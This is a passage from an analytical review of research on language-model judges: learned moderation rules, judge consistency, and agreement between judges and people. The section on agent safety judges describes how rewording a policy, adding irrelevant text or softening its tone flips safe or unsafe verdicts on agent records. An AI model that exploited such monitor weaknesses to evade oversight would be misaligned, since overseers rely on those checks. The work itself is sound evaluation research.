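| Accuracy, policy alone | 60.2% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
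| Accuracy with learned rules | 68.6% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| Errors fixed / right verdicts broken | 79 / 37 | 49 / 25 | 46 / 9 |
| Gain in macro-F1 (points) | 9.5 | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| False positives, before and after | 40.9%, 16.8% | 7.4%, 18.5% | 19.1%, 9.8% |

For the two sets of posts, the last row covers posts about protected groups that the judge wrongly called hate speech. For contracts, it covers clauses that the judge wrongly put in the more serious of two categories of unfairness.

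The judge had the opposite weakness on the social-bias posts. Many of them are jokes that rely on a stereotype without stating it, and missed hate speech outnumbered false accusations nine to one. The learned rules therefore made the judge flag more posts, which raised false positives. Only 27 harmless test posts mentioned the groups in question, so the rise from 7.4% to 18.5% was from two posts to five. That is too few to estimate a rate, but one would expect such rules to increase false positives.

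Two other versions of LEDGER had the same problem on these posts. One penalised any increase in false positives during learning but still wrongly flagged four of the 27, and its macro-F1 was slightly below that of the policy alone. The other wrongly flagged ten. The main results are for the version with the highest test accuracy. If Badhe and Tiwari chose it for that reason, the 80.0% figure is somewhat optimistic.

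The contract result is the strongest, because the written rules fixed five errors for every correct verdict they made wrong. But about half of the test clauses were unfair, compared with 10.7% in the full collection. A larger share of flags would therefore probably be wrong on whole contracts, as with CaseLaw on ordinary posts.

The test sets are small, but the accuracy gains are unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of test items. If the rules were as likely to make a correct verdict wrong as to make a wrong one correct, a split at least as uneven as 49 to 25 would occur less than 1% of the time, and the other two splits are even more uneven.

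But that calculation treats the rules as fixed. Badhe and Tiwari divided each dataset into training and test items only once, and a different division would have produced different rules. On the hate-speech posts, accuracy was 68.6% with rules from Gemini 4 Argon, 67.0% with rules from Claude Opus 5.5, and 65.8% when Gemini had half as many labelled posts. A difference of a point or two between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

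### Moving the rules to another judge

Badhe and Tiwari derived the hate-speech rules from Flash-Lite's errors and gave those rules unchanged to two other models, Google's Gemma 4 and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu. The table gives macro-F1.

| Judge | Policy alone | Rules written by Gemini 4 Argon | Rules written by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (used in learning) | 58.9 | 68.4 | 66.5 |
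| Gemma 4 | 58.3 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.9 | 67.9 | 64.9 |

The rules helped both new judges. GLM-5.2 had the lowest score with the policy alone and gained the most, so the three models probably shared many of the same errors. Gemma 4 gained about 70% as much as Flash-Lite did from Gemini's rules.

Neither model was also tested with rules learned from its own errors, so these results don't show how much the transfer reduced the rules' benefit. *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough guide, using small models trained to write classification instructions from labelled examples. Qwen benefited roughly half as much from instructions written by a model trained to instruct Llama as from those written by a model trained to instruct Qwen.

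Badhe and Tiwari tested transfer only on the hate-speech posts, and always with the same policy. Learning new rules after a policy change would require corrected labels, as updating Xiaohongshu's case library did.

### Would the examples have worked as well?

LEDGER's judge never received the labelled posts themselves as examples. Current models could take all 480 short posts in one prompt, so comparing that approach with written rules was feasible. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that using labelled posts can improve on a short policy, but not that written rules are the best way to use them.

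Xiao and colleagues made this comparison on 90 text-classification datasets, without any policy text. A model either saw the labelled examples or followed instructions that the trained writer had produced from them. The scores are average macro-F1.

| Labelled examples | Llama, shown examples | Llama, written instructions | Qwen, shown examples | Qwen, written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
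| 5 | 0.347 | 0.388 | 0.363 | 0.409 |
| 20 | 0.406 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.441 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.416 | 0.463 | 0.432 |
| 100 | 0.430 | 0.405 | 0.482 | 0.424 |

Written instructions scored higher than the examples themselves when there were 20 examples or fewer, and lower when there were 50 or more. Their scores peaked at 20 examples, while those for shown examples kept rising. A short instruction may be unable to convey everything that a hundred examples do. The models that wrote the instructions were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Gemini 4 Argon might make much better use of 480 posts.

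Written rules cost less to run than examples because they make prompts shorter. Llama did as well with instructions drawn from 20 examples as with 100 examples in the prompt, and the instruction prompt was about a thirteenth as long. LEDGER's rules add only 550 to 700 tokens (word fragments) to each request.

Retrieved examples have also worked better than detailed definitions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had language models classify political texts using a written codebook, the labelled examples most similar to each text, or both. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama 3.3 70B had a weighted F1 of 0.704 with the codebook, 0.805 with 20 examples and 0.806 with both. Examples alone also beat the codebook alone on the other two datasets, and with a smaller Mistral model.

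These examples were the nearest regardless of label. Searching separately within each category, as the Bluesky researchers did, gave lower scores in five of six comparisons. This supports the earlier suspicion that Bluesky's poor results with similar posts came partly from how the researchers selected examples for the prompt.

The same study gives reason not to treat accuracy as proof that a judge follows its rules. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions among the category names, so that "rally" might have the definition of another kind of protest. On reports of protests, Mistral followed the swapped definition 11% of the time and the label's original meaning 56% of the time. LEDGER's rules clearly change verdicts, but a judge that labels a post correctly and cites a rule may still have relied on the usual meaning of "hate speech".

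LEDGER's baseline policy is very short, so part of the gain may come from having more detailed rules of any kind, whether or not they come from labelled errors. On Bluesky, detailed rules taken mostly from a vendor's documentation worked better than bare definitions. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a language model wrote detailed moderation rules from web searches, and two small judges did better with them than with definitions alone or with a few examples. A fair test of LEDGER would include ten rules that an experienced moderator wrote without seeing the judge's errors.

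### Whose standard the rules record

LEDGER treats every disagreement with the annotators as the judge's error, even when the judge has applied the policy correctly, as it did with the post about lost keys. The policy classes profanity as offensive even when it is "directed at individuals, groups, or situations", while S2.B1 classes most profanity as normal if it attacks nobody. S2.B1 was the most successful rule of the ten, but some of its 19 corrections may be cases where the annotators departed from the policy.

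S1.B4 goes further and classes some stereotyping of demographic groups and migrants as offensive rather than hate speech, provided that the post doesn't incite violence, call people subhuman or use severe racial slurs. But the policy reserves "offensive" for posts that don't demean a protected group, and a stereotype can demean one. S1.B4 and a similar exception for casual insults removed 22 false positives for hate speech on the training posts. Some of the improvement in fairness may therefore come from a narrower definition of hate speech.

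The annotators often disagreed about this boundary. Each post's label is the majority vote of three people, so a rule learned from these labels can rest on a two-to-one split. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 according to *HateXplain* and 0.42 according to *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026). *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that 42.6% of all disagreement was between "hate speech" and "offensive". Two classifiers trained on the dataset were right on about 80% of the posts on which annotators had agreed and 58% of the others.

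The contract labels contain conventions too. Under the EU directive, a term the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if it goes against good faith and creates a significant imbalance that harms the consumer. Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018), in *CLAUDETTE*, explain that their annotators always marked a company's right to change its terms as potentially unfair, because the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on such clauses. That convention suits a tool that finds clauses for a lawyer to check. LEDGER's policy counts the same clauses as unfair, not just potentially unfair. One of the learned rules also makes it unfair to require customers to review the terms periodically for changes, a duty the policy doesn't mention.

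A lawyer can spot that addition by reading eleven rules, but would have trouble finding it in 480 labelled clauses. The lawyer could then add it to the policy openly, or delete it from the rules and accept that the judge will agree with the annotators less often.

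## Agent safety policies reworded without changing their meaning

A judge's verdicts should stay the same when an editor rewords a rule without changing what it requires. Such edits are routine. For example, a lawyer might replace "must not" with "is prohibited from", or move the exceptions to the top of the page. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how such edits affect judges that decide whether an AI agent behaved safely. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks itself, such as sending emails or running code.

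Each of the 500 test items is a record of a user's requests and an agent's actions, with human safety labels. Under the short base policy, a record is unsafe if the agent does any of six things, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorization.

A language model rewrote the policy in three ways meant to keep its meaning. The paper illustrates them with the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

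| Rewrite | Example |
|---|---|
| Sentence structure | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." |
| Exceptions first | A sentence allowing sharing with verified authorization, then a sentence banning it otherwise |

Three annotators compared rewrites with the original policies on six points, including how strong each prohibition was and which exceptions applied. A rewrite passed only if all three found no change on any point, and 97% passed the first time. The researchers replaced the rest with rewrites that passed. It is unclear whether the annotators checked every rewrite, because the paper reports 500 annotated pairs while its largest experiment used 1,500 rewrites of these three kinds.

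The synonym example also shows how hard it is to reword a policy without changing its meaning. An employer can authorize the release of a personnel file without the employee's consent, so a careful judge could treat the two clauses differently. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be legitimate.

### Subtracting the jitter

To allow for jitter, the researchers ran the original prompt three times, with the models' randomness at the lowest setting, and measured how often two runs disagreed. They then calculated:

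excess flip rate = flip rate after rewriting − jitter

The table averages the three kinds of rewrite. The first column of figures is the sum of the other two, which the paper reports.

| Judge | Flips after rewriting | Jitter | Excess flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
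| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Out of 1,000 verdicts, GPT-5.4-mini would change 79 after the policy is reworded, and Claude Haiku would change 43. But even with no rewording, GPT-5.4-mini would change about 68 and Haiku about 7, which leaves 11 changes attributable to the wording for GPT-5.4-mini and 36 for Haiku. Weng and colleagues say that GPT-5.4-mini would look like the least stable judge without this correction. Their figures don't quite support that, since DeepSeek and Gemini changed more verdicts in total, but the correction clearly matters.

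Subtracting jitter may also overcorrect. The flip rate appears to compare each new verdict with the majority of the three original runs, while jitter compares one run with another, and a majority varies less than a single run. Suppose a judge calls a record unsafe 90% of the time, whatever the wording. Two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority of three others only about 12% of the time. The excess flip rate would be about −6 percentage points, even though the wording had no effect.

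This error could be as large as half the jitter. GPT-5.4-mini's true excess could then be anywhere from 1.1% to 4.5%, and Haiku's from 3.6% to 4.0%, so it isn't certain which of the two is more sensitive to wording. Over-correction might also explain why GPT-5.4-mini's excess was −2.9% on R-Judge, the source of 200 of the records. The confidence interval was entirely below zero, which would mean the judge was more consistent when the wording changed than when it stayed the same.

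GPT-5.6-sol, which is larger than the other four models, had no measurable excess. Even with the largest possible error, its excess would be only about 2%.

### Which rewrites changed verdicts

Of the three kinds of rewrite, moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect on DeepSeek and Haiku. It flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts above jitter, with a wide confidence interval of 3.2% to 14.6%, and 6.4% of Haiku's. It flipped 6.6% of Gemini's, but changing the sentence structure flipped 10.4%. The paper's abstract gives 9.1% as the maximum for all three kinds of rewrite, but Gemini's 10.4% is higher. Synonyms had little effect on any judge except Gemini.

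Every policy writer has to choose the order of exceptions. LEDGER, for example, has its judge check exceptions before violations. That order may be sensible, but these results suggest that the order alone can change verdicts.

Rewording a policy can sometimes correct a judge's verdict. In one record, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe in all three runs with the original policy, then called it safe when a rewrite put the exceptions first. Weng and colleagues count the change as a failure because the record is clear and the policy's meaning had not changed, even though the new verdict was correct.

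Even irrelevant text can affect verdicts. When version numbers and review logs were added to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped. These reported figures include jitter, and subtracting it leaves 3.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 2.8% for Haiku, 1.4% for Gemini and nothing for DeepSeek. Of the 43 flips, 35 were from safe to unsafe, which suggests that the added text caused at least some of them, perhaps by making the policy look more official. Removing such text before sending a policy to a judge has no drawback.

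### Whether judges can tell an edit from a change

Because a judge that ignored its policy would pass any rewording test, Weng and colleagues also wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy. In the strict version, they used absolute terms and told the judge to treat doubtful cases as unsafe. In the lenient version, they covered the same six categories but required clear and significant harm, and told the judge to lean towards safe.

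Switching from strict to lenient flipped 32.0% of Haiku's verdicts, 35.0% of Gemini's, 61.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's, 70.5% of DeepSeek's and 59.0% of GPT-5.6-sol's. Of the 516 flips, 515 were from unsafe to safe, as they should have been.

With jitter left in both counts, the four smaller judges flipped between four and eight times as many verdicts after the real change as after the meaningless rewrites. The real change also moved verdicts almost entirely in one direction. These results contradict the researchers' conclusion that judges react to real changes and meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength" and "cannot tell the two apart".

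A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Weng and colleagues tested two slight changes of meaning, one of which weakened "must not" to "should avoid". These changes flipped about as many of the smaller judges' verdicts as the rewrites that kept the meaning. But a slight change should affect few verdicts, and the annotators found no change of meaning in 30% of the rewrites that were supposed to make one.

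The strict and lenient policies reveal a different problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. ASSEBench, the source of these records, has two human labels for each one, from a strict and a lenient standard. People's labels differed between the standards on 50 of the 200 records and stayed the same on the other 150. The paper's percentages give these counts:

| Judge | Flips on the 50 records where people's labels differed | Flips on the 150 where they did not |
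|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 102 |

Most of each judge's flips were on records where the human verdict stayed the same under the looser standard. The comparison is imperfect because people applied ASSEBench's two standards while the judges applied new policies, which may differ more from each other. Still, the judges seem to have overreacted. Their verdicts moved in the same direction as the policy, but DeepSeek flipped on two-thirds of the cases that people found clear under either standard. A developer who softens a policy's tone could get a much more permissive judge than intended.

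### What the composite score measures

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score, where 1 is best:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × unreasonable share)

The unreasonable share is the proportion of a judge's flips that occur on clear records after a rewrite that keeps the meaning. For Claude Haiku, it is 31%. Haiku loses 0.07 for its excess flips (5 × 0.4 × 0.036), nothing for direction, and 0.47 for the unreasonable share (5 × 0.3 × 0.31). The researchers call its score of about 0.47 "fragile".

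Most of that penalty comes from a number that isn't corrected for jitter. A hypothetical judge unaffected by wording, with jitter spread evenly over all records and rewrites, would still score 0.40 on Haiku's sample. Three of the five main rewrites keep the meaning, and two-thirds of the records that count towards Haiku's share are clear, so 3/5 × 2/3 = 40% of the judge's flips would count as unreasonable by chance alone. GPT-5.4-mini had a different sample, half of it clear, so the same judge would score 0.55 there.

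GPT-5.6-sol shows the problem most clearly. It had no excess flips and responded perfectly to the lenient policy, but 31% of its flips were unreasonable, so it scored 0.54 and also counts as fragile. Evenly spread jitter would make 40% of flips unreasonable on its sample. The result is a reason to worry about the model's jitter, but it is not evidence that wording affects the model.

The researchers acknowledge that the weights are their own judgment, and they chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result would be close to zero. Scores then range from 0.03 to 0.70, which they describe as a gap of more than a factor of 20. Without the multiplier, the same results range from 0.81 to 0.94.

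The rankings aren't stable either. With a second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges to the largest, 6.1%, and DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.66. When the researchers later repeated the original test, DeepSeek scored 0.48, possibly because the provider had updated the model. A developer should test the judge and policy in use, and look at the excess flip rate and the jitter separately.

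### Twenty-five judges and shorter instructions

Weng's team tested five judges on six-point policies. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges from eight developers on simpler instructions. Each of the 880 items had two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers also repeated the same wording to measure how much a judge's answers varied without any rewording. The table shows how much less often a judge gave the same answer across wordings than across repeats.

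| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Check a statement's accuracy | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response people preferred | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A yes-or-no compliance verdict is therefore likely to be more consistent than a score. After the researchers adjusted for similarities between models from the same developer, only the losses on coherence and accuracy were clearly above two points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

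*JudgeSense* also shows how subtracting jitter can mislead. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating 63.0% of the time when the prompt was identical and 62.8% of the time when the wording changed, a difference of only 0.2 points. But this judge is so unstable that a wording effect would be hard to detect. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result unless the judge gives the same answer to identical prompts at least 90% of the time, which is a sensible rule for anyone using excess flip rates.

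Jitter also depends on how a judge runs. Claude Haiku repeated its coherence rating 99.8% of the time with single requests, but 68.4% of the time inside agent software that sent it items in batches of fifty.

The study includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check, and it also tested the reworded instructions on people. Across five wordings, five judge models had an average Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.40, compared with 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. Ten human annotators using the same wordings reached 0.80.

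The gap between models and people is large, but the wordings were not exactly equivalent. When annotators scored how well the wordings matched in the task they described, the average was 76 out of 100. The criterion in one prompt is whether a reply is "understandable", and in another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. The models may have applied each wording literally while people ignored the difference.

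### Verdicts predicted from the rubric alone

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for a more basic failure, in which the judge responds to the criterion and neglects the answer. They trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the criterion's text alone. The classifier did better than chance on criteria from HealthBench and *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, with scores above 0.8 in some cases.

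The researchers argue that the right verdict shouldn't be predictable without seeing the answer. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Few answers recommend a double dose of warfarin, so a classifier can safely guess that an answer doesn't meet that HealthBench criterion. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would show how much of the effect is due to the judge.

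In a more direct second experiment, they reversed the meaning of each criterion and kept the answer the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Google's Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. When they instead kept the criterion and gave the judge one answer written to meet it and one written to violate it, the verdict changed in 37.7% of pairs.

Even a perfect judge would have a rate below 100% for reversed criteria, so these rates are less alarming than they look. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and the reversed version, "states that antibiotics treat viral infections". Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, so some may also be faulty despite the researchers' manual check. The low rates are still a good reason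 to test a small judge with reversed criteria before relying on it, but they are hard to generalize to larger models, given how consistently Weng's judges moved in the right direction.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring method

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the software that reads a model's reply. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on standard questions in 12 formats. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the researchers scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. When a judge model compared its written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation across formats fell from 0.28 to 0.005. On mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions was about as consistent across formats as the judge.

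Hua and colleagues reworded the questions for the models under test but kept the judge's instructions fixed, so their result is not evidence that judges are insensitive to their rubrics. It does show that researchers should check how a study turns replies into verdicts before blaming the model.

That advice applies to Gemini's result in the policy test. Weng's team asked for verdicts in a fixed data format, and Gemini often got the format wrong. Its excess flip rate is 7.6% if unreadable replies are left out and 26.6% if each one counts as a flip. Unreadable replies are a problem for anyone using the judge, but having the provider enforce the format might fix them without changing the policy's wording. The other judges always returned readable verdicts, so unreadable replies can't explain their flips.

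### Locking the rubric

The simplest way to avoid wording effects is to keep the wording fixed. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* with a system called RULERS. A language model first turns a rubric into a detailed checklist, with descriptions of each score and rules about what counts as evidence. RULERS saves this version with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change, and uses it for every item. The judge marks each checklist point as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text, which software can check. RULERS then rescales the scores using a method fitted on 200 human-scored items.

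On a set of school essays, GPT-4o mini's quadratic weighted kappa was 0.458 when it scored them with the original rubric. Score rescaling alone raised this to 0.541, and the full RULERS system reached 0.708. Removing just the locked checklist lowered the full system's kappa to 0.677, so locking accounts for only a small part of the gain.

Removing the lock lowered kappa on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07. Each drop is less than 1.5 times its standard error, so the evidence that locking improves agreement with people is consistent but weak.

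Hong and colleagues also tried reordered and paraphrased rubrics, and report that agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable. Individual scores may still have changed, because changes in opposite directions can leave overall agreement the same. The rescaling could also hide a shift that affects every score.

Locking the rubric prevents accidental changes, but it also preserves any mistake the model made when it wrote the checklist, and it offers no protection when the policy has to change. A developer can then use Weng's method, which is to run the old policy twice and the new one once on the same items, then read the cases where the verdict changed. The researchers calculate that, with 5% jitter, detecting an excess of five percentage points takes about 185 items and detecting three takes about 477.

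### Voting across runs or wordings

Repeating the prompt and taking the majority verdict reduces jitter. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, and 11 runs were needed for a 95% chance of matching the 50-run majority. Those figures probably overstate how many repeats compliance checking needs, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and used a higher randomness setting. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the differing verdicts reflect position bias as well as jitter.

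More runs can't remove an effect of wording, since they only give a better estimate of the judge's typical verdict with one particular prompt. Voting across several wordings addresses both the wording effect and the variation between runs. Subasic and colleagues compared scores from the original prompts with averages over five wordings on three datasets with human ratings. The original prompts' scores had correlations of 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 with the human ratings, and the averages had correlations of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54.

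Accepting a score only when more than half of the wordings produced it raised the correlations to 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. But this rule leaves out items without a majority score, including many of the hardest, so the averages are the fairer comparison. The researchers did not compare five wordings with five runs of one prompt at a higher randomness setting, so some of the gain from averaging may come from asking five times rather than from changing the wording.

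For yes-or-no verdicts, voting across wordings seems to add little. The original prompt matched the majority in 94.7% of cases, so a developer could make the extra calls only when two wordings disagree. A developer could also vote across different models. For any two judges in Weng's test, both flipped on less than a fifth of the records where at least one did, so the other models would often outvote one model's wording errors.

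### The missing test with graded examples

The judges in all of these experiments worked from written instructions without graded examples. RULERS uses human-scored items, but only to rescale the results. The experiments therefore can't show whether graded examples would make a judge steadier.

Examples could plausibly make a judge less sensitive to rewording. If a prompt includes a record in which the agent shared data with permission and people called it safe, moving the policy's exception for authorized sharing might affect the verdict less. In Zheng's early experiment, sample comparisons made GPT-4 more consistent when two answers swapped places. Rewording the policy can't affect CaseLaw's verdicts unless moderators change their labels. But a judge's results can also depend on which examples it sees, as the essay and interview experiments showed.

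A direct test would run the same policy rewrites with and without a fixed set of graded examples and compare the excess flip rates. Testing the examples themselves is harder, because three annotators can compare the wording of two versions of a clause and agree that they mean the same thing, but they can't do this with two sets of verdicts. Both sets might fit the policy and still suggest different rules, as the bank's four past decisions did. The researchers would need to replace each example with one that has the same verdict for the same reason, after people had written down those reasons.

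## When judges agree with one another but not with people

A judge can apply the wrong standard consistently, and several judges can share the same wrong standard. Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft Research looked for this problem in answers to health and daily-life questions in Indian languages.

Their study covers 42 judges: 15 general models and 27 versions that the researchers adapted with examples or training. The clearest comparison uses five of the general models (GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B), which scored 1,182 chatbot answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Three people also scored every answer. The criteria were task quality (whether the answer meets requirements a rater can check), linguistic acceptability (whether it sounds grammatical and natural to a native speaker) and hallucinations (whether it contains unsupported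 content).

The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two raters.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |

On the last two criteria, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but much less with people. Random error can't explain this. If judges and people were measuring the same quality, each with their own random errors, the correlation between a judge and a person would be the geometric mean of the correlation between two judges and the correlation between two people. For linguistic acceptability, that would be about 0.36, but the actual figure is 0.21. The judges therefore share a standard that people don't.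 For task quality, the predicted correlation is 0.50 and the actual one is 0.42, so the judges share some bias there too.

Mukherjee and colleagues call task quality objective and the other two criteria subjective. Hallucinations don't fit that division well, because whether a claim has support is a question of fact. The judges could not look anything up, which may matter more than subjectivity. The contrast also depends on a single checkable criterion. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person correlations varied widely by language; it was 0.227 in Bengali and 0.005 in Telugu.

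Judges agreed with people even less on a second set of answers, which responded to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Across four criteria, the scores from 14 general models had an average correlation of 0.093 with human scores and 0.180 with one another. When judges chose the better of two answers, their kappa was 0.445 with other judges and 0.128 with people.

The researchers chose a few questions to illustrate what the judges may be missing. When someone asked how to complain about a health centre that demands money for treatment, the judges favoured detailed instructions for filing a complaint. People also cared about the risk of retaliation from the only clinic nearby. For a parent asking where to take a child with a cut forehead, the judges favoured a plastic surgeon, while people considered the cost and which doctors were within reach.

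The judges' prompt had one line for each criterion, and none mentioned cost, access or fear. A rubric that named these concerns might have made the judges agree more with people, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not try one. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about short, general criteria than about detailed policies.

### Comparing like with like

Researchers often compare a judge with the average of several human scores, which makes the judge look better. An average is easier to match because it cancels some of each rater's random errors. On task quality, the five judges had a correlation of 0.519 with the average of the three raters, but only 0.418 with a single rater. Two people had a correlation of 0.474 with each other. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would wrongly suggest that the judges did better than people.

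The correlations in the table avoid this by using single raters throughout. Mukherjee and colleagues also made a matched comparison with averages. They set aside each rater in turn, averaged the other two raters' scores, and compared both the judge's score and the excluded rater's score with that average. For example, if three people score an answer 2, 1 and 0 and the judge scores it 1, excluding the first person leaves an average of 0.5, which is compared with both the judge's 1 and that person's 2.

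The judges' shares of human agreement are nearly the same in the matched comparison as before. The matched comparison also allows a fair test of whether a panel of judges does better than a single judge.

### What averaging several judges can fix

Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores of different numbers of judges and compared each average with the same two-person target. They report the results as angles, whose cosines are the correlations in this table. The last column is an estimate that assumes additional raters would agree with one another as closely as the three in the study did.

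| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | One person | Five people (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Averaging clearly helps, because it cancels errors that judges make separately. Five model judges averaged together did better than one person on task quality and nearly as well on hallucinations. But they did much worse than five people probably would, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that the judges share.

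The researchers also conclude that no panel of such judges, however large, would match even one person on the two subjective criteria. They assume that each added judge improves the result by about 0.6 times as much as the previous one. Averages usually level off more slowly, because their random error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of judges. A curve based on that slower rate closely fits their results for two to five judges. As the panel grows, the curve approaches about 0.47 for hallucinations and 0.44 for linguistic acceptability, both slightly above the result for one person. A large enough panel might therefore match one person, but it would still fall far short of several people.

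Other researchers have measured how many errors judges share. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391 on the main dataset, making the nine judges equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. The best single judge matched the panel on that dataset and beat it on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli identified the best judge using the same labels that measured its accuracy, which slightly overstates that accuracy, but a developer with some human labels could make a similar choice.

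Models from different developers don't necessarily make independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On pairs of answers from a safety dataset, their accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Some of those shared "errors" may come from a common view of safety that differs from the annotators', which is a problem for a developer who wants a judge to enforce a particular policy.

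Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined five small open models with six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The combined panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the chatbot pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude and Grok alone.

### Judges and human labels on seven rubric datasets

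*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. All four judges read the same criteria, without graded examples. The table gives the average quadratic weighted kappa on criteria with ordered levels.

| Items | Two judges | A judge and the human label | One rater and the other raters |
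|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Answers to Reddit questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat replies that use given facts | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chat replies in a given persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven datasets. This doesn't by itself show that judges are worse than people. On four of the six datasets with several raters, judges agreed with the label more closely than one rater agreed with the others. This comparison slightly favors the judges, because the label averages all the ratings, while each rater is compared with the average of the others. But as Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge, noisy labels could still explain much of why judges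 agree less with the labels than with one another.

The essays are a clearer failure, because the raters agreed well with one another but not with the judges. People put 36.3% of their essay scores in the top two levels, while no judge in this group put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the rubric text, such as how many small mistakes a top essay may contain. They did not test whether sample essays would fix the mismatch. One exception to their explanation is Perplexity's Decider, another classifier, which used the same rubric text and gave exactly the right essay score 51.0% of the time, about as often as a human rater (51.4%). Its developers trained it on more than 600,000 examples, which may have taught it such conventions, but nobody has established why it did so well.

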